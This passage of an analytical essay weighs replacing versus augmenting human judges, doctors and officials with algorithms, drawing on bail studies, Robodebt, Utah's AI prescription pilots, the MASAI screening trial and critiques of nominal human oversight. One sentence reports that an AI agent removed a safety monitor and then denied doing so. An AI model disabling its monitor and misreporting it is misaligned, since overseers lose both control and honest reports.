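Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30%. Judges' estimates average exactly 30% but have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so their mean squared error is 0² + 20², or 400. A formula that always gives 40% has a mean squared error of 10² + 0², or 100. The formula is more accurate than the judges, even though only the formula is biased.

In one of the book's main legal examples, 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same offender. About half the variance among judges arose because some were harsher overall, and the other half because they disagreed about which offenders deserved harsher treatment. Real defendants also face variation within a single judge, who may decide the same case differently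 on another day.

Observational studies suggest that real courts are noisy too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even where courts assigned the cases at random. They also cite evidence that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming less likely to grant a request just because they granted the last one.

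Judges often seem to follow simple rules, which weakens the argument that their decisions vary because they consider more than a formula can. In one bail experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule that used only two facts best matched the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. If judges already follow short rules, a written rule would at least apply to every defendant in the same way.

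Two problems remain. Some of the variation between judges comes from their values, and a formula removes it only after someone has decided whose values to use. A formula's errors also fall consistently on the same kinds of people. If judges scatter around the right answer, their decisions about a group of defendants may be about right on average, though many individuals in it suffer. A formula that overestimates the group's risk will be unfair to the whole group until somebody corrects it. Because its errors are consistent, it is more important to test a formula before using it, and easier to repair it afterwards.

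### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues looked for these weaknesses in the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Bail suits the comparison because New York law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant will come back to court. The researchers use "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear, so their main New York results are mostly about missed court dates.

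Researchers trained a machine-learning model on facts such as the defendant's record and current charge, then tested it on other defendants. The model builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of offending, and judges released almost half of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed a court date and 62.7% committed another crime.

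That does not prove the judges misjudged the risk. They may have known these defendants were risky and released them anyway because they thought detention was a grave harm. The records are also incomplete, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

The researchers dealt with both problems by using the differences between judges. In New York, a case goes to whichever judge is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose each sees 1,000 people, and the lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge 800. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 900 releases, whose later behaviour is on record, and calculate what would have happened if the court had also jailed the 100 whom the model ranked as riskiest. They can then compare this with the strict judge's results from jailing 100 more people, without having to guess how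 any jailed defendant would have behaved.

Most of the strict judges' extra detentions came from outside the top of the risk ranking, which suggests that these judges weren't simply applying a lower threshold. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have reached their detention rate by jailing everyone in the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of their extra detentions came from that group. The table shows the consequences by comparing the stricter judges with the most lenient fifth.

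| Who chooses the extra detentions | Increase in detention rate | Reduction in crime |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 13.0 percentage points | 18.7% |
| The model, with the same reduction in crime | 6.3 percentage points | 18.7% |
| The model, with the same number of detentions | 13.0 percentage points | 32.9% |

The researchers then simulated a more radical policy in which the model ranked every defendant and the court released people in that order. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the version the researchers published in 2018, this policy would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in detentions, or cut detentions by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Each result improves one outcome without worsening the other, so lenient and strict judges should both prefer it to the existing decisions, however they weigh a needless detention against a crime.

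A model could produce such gains by jailing more minority defendants, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this. They found that a suitable ranking could reduce crime, detention and racial disparities together. Human judges already contribute to such disparities. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2020) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of release decisions, after accounting for differences in the risk of misconduct.

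The judges did badly partly because they were inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, then released defendants in the order it predicted judges would prefer. This imitation of the judges did much better than the judges themselves. On the whole, the judges' departures from their usual patterns made their decisions worse, although some may have reflected valuable information missing from the file, such as a defendant's evident remorse. Judges were also too ready to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and too harsh on low-risk people who faced a serious one.

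The researchers found a similar pattern among 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties across the United States.

### From simulated gains to real ones

These gains come from a simulation, and no court has observed them. The researchers had to assume that jailed defendants, if released, would behave like released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have jailed someone for a threat made in the courtroom, which was not in the model's data. Kleinberg and colleagues found broadly similar results under quite extreme assumptions about such hidden facts, so these facts probably reduce the gains without eliminating them. They nevertheless said that they did not mean their figures to suggest that algorithms should make the decisions, and that in practice courts would surely use algorithms as aids.

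A harder objection is that judges may have aims the model left out. A judge who releases a high-risk mother and jails a lower-risk man may have misjudged their risks, or may have considered the mother's children. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) returned to the New York records with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He tested whether accurate predictions, combined with some preferences of a permitted kind, could explain a judge's choices, and counted the choices as systematic mistakes only if no such preferences fit.

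By this demanding standard, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving the judges in charge. Replacing every decision could give better or worse results, depending on the court's goals. Rambachan's work therefore supports replacing only some decisions, and a court would first need to find out where its judges go wrong.

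Courts would also need a good enough algorithm. The pretrial scores that American courts use tend to be simpler than the New York model, which researchers built for a study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that six pretrial tools used by courts scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy. This is the chance that a tool rates a random defendant who goes on to offend or miss court as riskier than a random one who does neither, so a coin toss would score 0.5. In a Wisconsin study, one widely used score would have produced more false positives than the judges did. Meehl's argument does not support using an algorithm that decides worse than judges do.

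Even a clear result may not settle which decider is better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation for Virginia, where judges receive recommendations to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and reduced the number of people in prison, but slightly increased reoffending. That matched the legislature's aim of sending fewer low-risk offenders to prison, but a citizen who gave more weight to preventing crime could reasonably prefer the judges' own decisions.

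### Judging the judges by their work

Most legal decisions have no later outcome to check. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019), then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed comparing human and machine judges by their written opinions instead. Volokh argued that if a human panel regularly rates a program's opinions above those of human judges, and its operators can protect it from hacking, we should in principle accept it as a judge. It would be no less reliable and would cost less. Volokh thought that how the program reached its opinions should not count against it.

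This argument has some merit, since nobody can inspect what happens in a human judge's head either, and parties appeal against the written reasons. But a program could write a persuasive opinion that misstated the evidence, and a panel that read only the opinions would not notice. The panel would need the whole case file, as an appeal court has. The panel would also tend to favour opinions that fit its own values, so a program might win by learning what its members already believe. Language models can now write legal opinions, so researchers can run such comparisons, and they have begun testing the models on legal cases.

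Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that an AI system might accurately predict how a good judge would decide, but it would do so from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and these are not the right sort of rationale for a valid judgment. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection. Its weakness is that a defendant who receives a correct decision and a sound explanation may not care whether the explanation produced the decision. Someone who does care probably wants a judge who can answer for the decision, and Volokh's contest does not measure that.

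In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) directs a more provocative version of this argument at textualists, who believe judges should apply the words of a law as written. He imagines a new republic in 2030 where elected people write the laws and a state-run language model, better than the typical federal judge at interpreting texts, applies them. Citizens can ask the model in advance whether a planned action is legal. Kieffaber claims that textualists have to welcome this arrangement and that those who refuse are not really textualists. He may be right about consistency, but a textualist who refuses might have found a good reason to doubt that judging is only a matter of reading texts.

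### People who get no expert

Many people cannot get a good judge or doctor, at least not soon, so for them the alternative to a machine's decision is often no decision. Tens of millions of people are waiting for Indian and Brazilian courts, and a patient with no doctor nearby may go without treatment. Comparing a machine with a good judge or doctor overlooks these people.

Suppose 100 patients need a prescription. Doctors decide correctly in 95% of cases but have time for only 60 patients, so 57 get the right decision, three get a wrong one and 40 get none. A machine that is right in 90% of cases but can handle all 100 gives 90 patients the right decision and ten a wrong one. The machine is less accurate but helps more people. Whether it does more good overall depends on how harmful its seven extra errors are compared with 40 people going without, so the answer could differ between a mild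 skin cream and a powerful heart drug.

Companies that sell medical AI rely heavily on this argument. Matt Pavelle, co-founder of the health company Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States result from patients not taking their medication, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. He has an interest in citing a large figure, but the difficulty is real. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also lists cost and a shortage of providers as obstacles to renewing a prescription.

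Critics can fairly worry that machines will become a permanent, cheap substitute for doctors in poor communities. A government that can offer poor patients a machine has less reason to train doctors for them, while richer patients would go on seeing doctors. That is a reason to keep paying for doctors, but it does not justify withholding a safe machine from someone who needs medicine this week.

### Robodebt

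The same wish to save money and handle more cases can lead an agency to replace people without checking that the replacement is better. Australia's government did this with Robodebt, which began on a large scale in 2016 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the total evenly among the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. The scheme would assign her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She would then appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming, although she had truthfully reported earning nothing.

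Officials had previously investigated such mismatches before claiming a debt, for instance by asking employers for pay records. The scheme largely dropped this step and left recipients to disprove the figure, often with years-old payslips. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts calculated this way.

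Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no AI, so it is not evidence about how accurate modern AI is. It would also have failed Meehl's test, because averages were plainly worse evidence than the payslips they replaced. It is relevant because it shows what institutions do in practice. The government had a financial reason to believe in the calculation, and the officials who might have noticed the errors were no longer looking at the files. A rule that applies the same mistake to everyone with irregular work can do far more damage than officials who make different mistakes, and the people Robodebt harmed had little money or time to fight it.

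### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is moving towards replacement more cautiously. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic's AI system begin renewing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient proves who she is, answers questions about her health and pays a $4 fee, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The system can renew only what a licensed professional has already prescribed. It cannot change a treatment or supply controlled drugs, and it passes difficult cases to a doctor.

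Human review is supposed to shrink as evidence accumulates. A doctor must authorise every renewal in the first phase, then the company will check 10% of cases in the second and a random sample in the third. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon. But the trial was still a case of augmentation seven months after the launch, when Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop.

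In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. The system sent the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in nearly a third of these. The sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed it, though the state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, adds that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other.

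Utah's medical licensing board has been one of the trial's main critics. Its members learned of the trial from the news, and in March eleven of them asked the state to stop it, citing side effects and drug interactions. A safety review of Australia's Robodebt scheme might have begun with people like them. Utah's officials defended their vetting of the company and later set up a joint working group with the board.

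Utah has meanwhile gone further. In September 2026 Nolla Health began a trial there in which AI issues first prescriptions, initially for creams and other topical treatments for non-severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes on its own for 500 more, with a doctor reviewing its decisions daily, and after that doctors check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance. Two other new pilots, for prescription renewals and pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, pointed out that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and questioned whether the acne system needs approval as a medical device.

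These decisions are sensible ones on which to test replacement because they are routine, they depend mostly on medical facts, and a doctor can correct many errors before they do lasting harm. Utah has also kept human review available in some of its trials. Under the terms for another company, Legion Health, the system must hand over to a clinician if a patient shows signs of suicidal thinking or asks for a human review, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The state did not waive the company's liability for harm.

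Agreement with doctors cannot show that the machine decides better than they do, because a system that copied them perfectly would always agree with them and never improve on their judgement. To show that it decides better, Utah would have to find out whether patients who use the system miss fewer doses than those who do not, and suffer no more side effects. About three months into the Doctronic trial, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The office had scheduled most measurements of patient outcomes for later phases.

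## The case for combining people and machines

Utah's officials treat a doctor's approval of each AI renewal as a safeguard they can relax as evidence accumulates. Those who favour combining people and machines would rather keep the doctor, because they think a machine should help the person in charge decide better, but that person should still make the decision.

Supporters of combining people and machines give two independent reasons. The first is that people and machines know different things and make different errors, so together they may do better than either would alone. Experiments can test this claim, and it could become false as machines improve. The second is that a decision needs both facts and values, and supporters hold that machines can supply the facts while people supply the values. This claim is partly about who has the right to choose.

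### From Licklider to company policy

The title of Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) comes from biology. A fig tree needs a particular insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larvae feed inside the tree. Licklider hoped that people and computers would come to depend on each other as closely. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. Once he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see what they meant. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

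He proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He contrasted this partnership with automated systems in which people do only the jobs that engineers have failed to automate, which he suggested calling "humanly extended machines". A judge who merely signs orders a machine has drafted would be part of one.

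The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) had a wider ambition in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He wanted to increase people's ability to understand complex situations and solve problems in them, and he included the work of diplomats and attorneys. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen with a computer as his "clerk". The computer draws the hillside from any angle and calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

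Engelbart thought of a trained person and his or her tools, language and methods as one system to improve. If he was right, a court that buys a better risk score may not make better decisions until it also trains its judges and changes its procedures.

Professional bodies have since adopted the idea. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to the AMA's *Artificial intelligence vs. augmented intelligence*, the term stresses AI's role in enhancing human intelligence rather than replacing it. When the AMA passed its first policy on AI in 2018, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that combining AI with an "irreplaceable human clinician" could achieve more than either alone. He was expressing a hope, not reporting a finding, and the AMA's members are themselves clinicians.

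AI companies now write similar aims into the rules for their products. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Model Spec's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

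*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes new guidance on what a model should do when it predicts what a person would choose. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it and help her think it over. It should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. This rule would apply even if the prediction were perfect, as in Heidari and Mohseni's election example.

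Licklider had been more tentative, writing that people would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years". His qualification seems to be about what computers could do at the time. OpenAI's rule is about who is entitled to decide, so better models would not make it obsolete.

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the aims in the Model Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company had reported a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Most of the Model Spec's rules are defaults that developers and users can change, so a developer could presumably still build a service that makes people's choices for them.

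The five values can also conflict, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. Suppose a patient tells the model she is exhausted and wants it to pick her treatment. The model can do as she asks, or it can protect her agency by explaining the options again and leaving the choice to her, which she has just said she does not want.

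### Different knowledge and different errors

Licklider described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" that can nevertheless change their approach when they learn something new. Computers were fast and accurate but could do only what their programs provided for. He therefore wanted people to handle very unlikely situations, which he pointed out are common when added together. Suppose 100 complications each occur independently in one case in 1,000. A programmer might reasonably ignore any one of them, but at least one will occur in about 10% of cases (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

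The professor's broken leg in Meehl's example is one such complication. Language models have reduced this human advantage, but people still learn many things that never reach the machine, such as what a patient looks like when she walks into the room.

Combining a person and a machine can also help when they have the same information, provided that they make different mistakes. Suppose a radiologist and a machine each miss 20 of every 100 cancers. If they miss the same 20, the machine adds nothing. If their errors are independent, only 4 of the 100 will escape both (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), and at least one of them will detect the other 96.

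False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the person and the machine each wrongly suspect 5% of healthy women, between them they will wrongly suspect almost 10%. A clinic that recalls every woman whom either suspects will find more cancers but frighten nearly twice as many healthy women. To avoid this, somebody must work out which of the two is right when they disagree, and people are often bad at that. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and machines did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Supporters of combination can answer that many partnerships are poorly designed, and point to a very large trial of a carefully designed one.

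### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, but breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested a way to use them more selectively. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI support, and excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

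In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. Mammograms with lower scores went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman on its own.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. For every 100 women, standard screening requires 200 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 112. Each mammogram needs at least one reading, so only about 12 could have had a second.

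Less reading could mean more missed cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's screening has found nothing and before her next one is due, or within two years of her last scheduled one. They also measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

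| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Number of invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The women in the AI group had fewer interval cancers, a result Lund University announced under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the trial does not establish that AI support was the reason. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance, in this case 20%.

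The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. At the upper limit, AI support would lead to roughly three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women. Because that limit is below 1.20, the researchers could conclude that AI support does not increase interval cancers by 20% or more. They could not conclude that it reduces them, because the confidence interval includes 1, meaning no difference. If AI support made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

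The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if it misses just as many. The percentages in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, which fits the 29% increase the researchers reported earlier. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding them early is good for women whose cancer would have spread, but much less so for women whose cancer would never have caused problems. Later screening rounds may show how many women had each kind of cancer.

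Even interpreted cautiously, this result is impressive. The health service did little more than half of the reading, found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. It is the best evidence so far that people and a machine can work well together when somebody has planned how to divide the work. A judge who receives a score must decide how far to trust it, whereas here the score mainly determined how much human attention each case got. Agrawal and colleagues recommend something similar in their model of scarce attention, though they would let the machine handle some cases alone.

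The trial compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not. No group had AI read the mammograms alone, so the trial does not show whether radiologists with AI did better than AI alone would have. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the results do not support replacing professionals, because a radiologist still read every scan. She is right, but the results are not evidence against replacement either.

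### Facts from machines, values from people

Breast screening is a favourable case because nearly everyone agrees on its purpose, but the researchers still had to make value judgements. By choosing a margin of 20%, they treated any smaller increase in interval cancers as acceptable in a method that saves reading work. Someone also had to choose the score above which a mammogram would get a second reader. A lower cut-off would have meant more work and probably fewer missed cancers.

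Under the proposed division of labour, the machine in the pretrial example estimates the chance of a crime, and the judge decides how bad a needless detention is compared with a crime. If every decision divided this neatly, machines could become as good as possible at the facts without people losing any authority over the values. But someone has to choose which facts the machine supplies, and that choice can largely determine the result.

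Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of missing a court date and a 2% chance of committing a violent crime, while another has a 10% chance of missing court and an 8% chance of violence. A tool that predicts missed court dates will rate the first defendant as three times as risky as the second, while a tool that predicts violence will rate the second as four times as risky as the first. Both tools could be perfectly accurate. A judge who sees only one score may think she is weighing the facts for herself, when the choice of tool has already determined which harm she will consider.

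The choice of data raises similar questions. A designer might find that including defendants' home addresses makes the predictions slightly more accurate, but also raises the scores of people from poor neighbourhoods, whatever they have done themselves. She has to choose between accepting more errors and judging people partly by where they live, and she cannot find out which is right by collecting more data.

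The information on the screen also matters. Licklider admitted that the ease of the clerical work had influenced his choice of problems "to an embarrassingly great extent." A machine changes which questions are easy to answer. If a judge can see a defendant's chance of reoffending at once but would have to make three telephone calls to learn who will look after the defendant's children, she will probably think more about reoffending.

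Engelbart would have expected the labels to matter too. He counted language among the means of augmentation, because the concepts people use to divide up the world shape how they think about it. A judge whose software sorts defendants into low, medium and high risk may start to see three kinds of people, even though risk varies continuously.

Like a machine, a clerk who summarises a file influences what the judge will notice, and he leaves no record of what he omitted. Machines can even give the judge less one-sided information. A court could ask for an estimate of the chance that a defendant would lose his job or home if detained, and display it beside the chance that he would commit a crime if released. The judge would then have information about both harms she has to weigh, provided someone had first decided that the harm of detention was worth measuring.

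### Setting the choices openly

Supporters of combining people and machines can accept that values enter at every stage and still defend the division of labour. They can argue that people should make the value choices in public, record their reasons and change the choices that turn out badly. New York's legislature did something like this for bail when it required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. A citizen who thinks the risk of violence should count knows what the rule is and can campaign to change it.

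Li and colleagues give the most developed version of this reply. They argue that institutions can automate most of the work, including routine checking, as long as an identifiable person or body keeps the authority to set and revise the system's goal. When a goal is unclear, they say, a machine can use information to help clarify what people already intend. But adopting a new goal or changing an old one takes authority, and being well informed does not give a machine that authority. For policy choices, they would therefore have AI provide analysis and advice and leave the decision to whoever is entitled to make it.

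They also explain that somebody has to keep looking outside the system because a program that checks its own records cannot detect an error that leaves those records unchanged. Their example is the reference list of a scientific paper, where a reference to an article that does not exist can look exactly like a genuine one. A reader has to search the published literature to tell them apart.

The same reasoning applies to risk scores that use arrests to measure crime. Testing such a score against more arrest records cannot show that arrests are a misleading measure. A court would need other evidence, such as victim surveys, to discover that the score did not serve the court's purpose.

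The main weakness of the reply is that the people who can revise these choices are seldom those who make the decisions. A judge cannot retrain the court's risk tool, and a radiologist cannot change the cut-off for a second reading on her own. A court that bought its tool from a company may have no right to change it either. Human values may then govern the system while the values of the person deciding the case have little effect. That might satisfy someone who wants democratic control over bail, but not someone who wants a judge to respond to the defendant in front of her. Li and colleagues leave it to society to judge whether those who set the goal do so legitimately.

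There is also the question of how often people need to check a machine that carries out a long series of steps. Let p be the chance that each step is right, given that all the earlier ones were. A run of L steps is then entirely right with a probability of at least pᴸ. If the institution wants this probability to be at least t, the longest run it should allow between checks is

L* = ln t / ln p, rounded down.

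With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, Li and colleagues calculate that someone should check after every 13 steps. If p rises to 0.99, the same formula allows 68 steps between checks. People therefore need to check the work less often as machines become more reliable. They keep the authority to change the goal, because that authority doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes.

### The lesson of chess

Chess is the usual warning that partnerships between people and machines may not last. In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, Schneier (2025) recounts that for most of history the best players were human. In the 1990s the computer Deep Blue beat the best of them, and for some time after that a good player with a good computer could beat either alone, but now the best computer wins on its own.

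The human partner stopped being useful in chess because computers became much better at judging moves. The rules define what counts as winning, so each move is either better or worse for that purpose. The human can only agree with the computer or, nearly always, make the position worse.

Schneier, a security technologist, expects the same to happen with decisions that depend on facts. He thinks people and AI will do best together for a time, and then the best AI will probably surpass both. Licklider conceded that machines might eventually do most thinking better than people. He predicted only a "fairly long interim" of partnership, which he said might last 10 years or 500.

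If they are right, the argument from different errors will eventually fail, sooner for some tasks than for others. The MASAI partnership could be an early case, because later tests and the passage of time eventually show whether a woman had cancer, so researchers can measure accuracy much as they can in chess. A future trial might find that the machine alone misses no more cancers than the machine and a radiologist together. The radiologist's reading would then add expense and perhaps errors, and a health service would need some other reason to keep it.

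Schneier thinks facts cannot settle decisions about conflicting values, such as immigration policy or one neighbour's right to play music against another's right to quiet. Machines might apply the rules once people have agreed on them and send the hard cases back, but he expects people to keep making the basic value judgements.

The analogy does fail here, because nobody can say that a machine has won at immigration policy without first saying what the policy is for. But without an agreed measure of success, nobody can show that a person and a machine together decide better than the machine alone, or the reverse. Supporters of combining the two would have to argue instead that people are entitled to make such decisions, which brings them close to Weizenbaum's position.

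Most real decisions also have a part that does resemble chess. A government choosing an immigration policy needs to know how each option would affect wages, housing and the safety of refugees, and a machine may come to predict all of these better than any official. Officials would then only have to decide how much each effect matters. That job would still be important, but much narrower than the one Licklider gave people, which included forming the hypotheses and judging the computer's results.

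Institutions can also make a decision resemble chess by choosing a single measure for it. If a court assessed its bail system only by the number of missed court dates, the New York study suggests that machines would do better than judges. The court might then conclude that judges had nothing left to contribute to bail. But it would have stopped counting the harm of detention, which it had relied on judges to weigh.

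## The objection that human oversight is often only nominal

A partnership between a person and a machine is worth having only if the person contributes something. Suppose a benefits office installs software that recommends stopping certain payments, and a caseworker approves every recommendation within seconds. The result for claimants is the same as if the software had decided alone, though the office can call this augmentation because a person makes each decision. Sceptics believe that many arrangements work like this, and that institutions are therefore replacing human judgement without announcing it and perhaps without intending to.

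### Duties that people cannot perform

The most thorough case for this view is Green's (2021) *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that describe what people should do when a public agency uses an algorithm. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion to depart from the machine's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, so that officials don't just rubber-stamp the output.

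Green argues that none of these rules protects people reliably. Restrictions on fully automated decisions do not cover most of the controversial cases, because a person usually makes the final decision in criminal justice and child welfare. An agency covered by such a restriction may be able to avoid it by hiring someone to click "approve".

Discretion helps only if officials can tell when the machine is wrong, and Green finds that they mostly cannot. Police officers in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges are much more willing to depart from risk scores, but often do so in ways that make the results worse.

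The policies that call for meaningful involvement do not define it, but Green finds three common elements in them. The official must have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Many officials already have that authority. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result have not made people better at using its predictions, and in some experiments they increased trust in wrong predictions.

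It can also be hard to consider everything relevant after seeing a risk score. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw one gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without noticing. In the pretrial example, a score is supposed to inform the judge's estimate of p, the chance of a crime. These experiments suggest that it can also lower L, the weight she gives to a needless detention, which is the value judgement the court meant to leave to her.

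Some of this evidence comes from experiments with laypeople, and one field study suggests that human oversight can sometimes work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green calls it an open question how much oversight could improve with better training and design, though he doubts that they could remove the problem.

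Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence by a judge who had seen the defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts rearrest. The court allowed such scores as long as judges use their discretion and do not let the score determine the sentence. It upheld this sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one anyway. As Green points out, a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If scores do change sentences, they have to be accurate and fair, and telling judges to use their discretion does not make them so.

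Agencies can point to human oversight to play down a system's influence when critics object to it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". If something goes wrong, an agency can also blame the official who approved the result.

Green concludes that policymakers who do not trust an algorithm without many overrides should improve it or stop using it. This seems slightly too strict. A tool may have a known gap that a person can fill, as when an observer notices the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example. But the agency would need evidence that its staff notice such things, and Green found no policy that required agencies to collect this evidence before adopting a system.

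### Why monitoring suits people badly

Engineers met this problem decades earlier in the control rooms of automated plants. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained how automation can create new difficulties for the human operator instead of removing the old ones. Designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) describes as "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

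People are bad at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automating the easy parts of a job can also make the hard parts harder, because an operator who no longer gets practice with ordinary situations has less of a feel for unusual ones. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators seldom have to step in.

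Bainbridge's deepest point is that an institution usually adopts a machine because it makes some decisions better than people do, and then asks those same people to judge whether its decisions are right. She called this "an impossible task". A caseworker who could reliably spot the software's mistakes would need to make better decisions than the software, at least in the cases where it fails.

Human oversight is easier in some ways in courts and benefits offices than in control rooms, and harder in others. A judge seldom has to take over within seconds, and she can put a case aside and come back to it. But a plant operator who misses a fault will often find out soon afterwards, whereas a caseworker who wrongly stops a payment may never hear of it if the claimant gives up.

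*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes up a more hopeful side of Bainbridge's argument. It treats the variability of human performance as an asset that automated systems need, though engineers tend to regard it as a fault. If that is right, an institution should give its staff work that uses their adaptability, and approving a queue of recommendations hardly uses it.

### What real oversight needs

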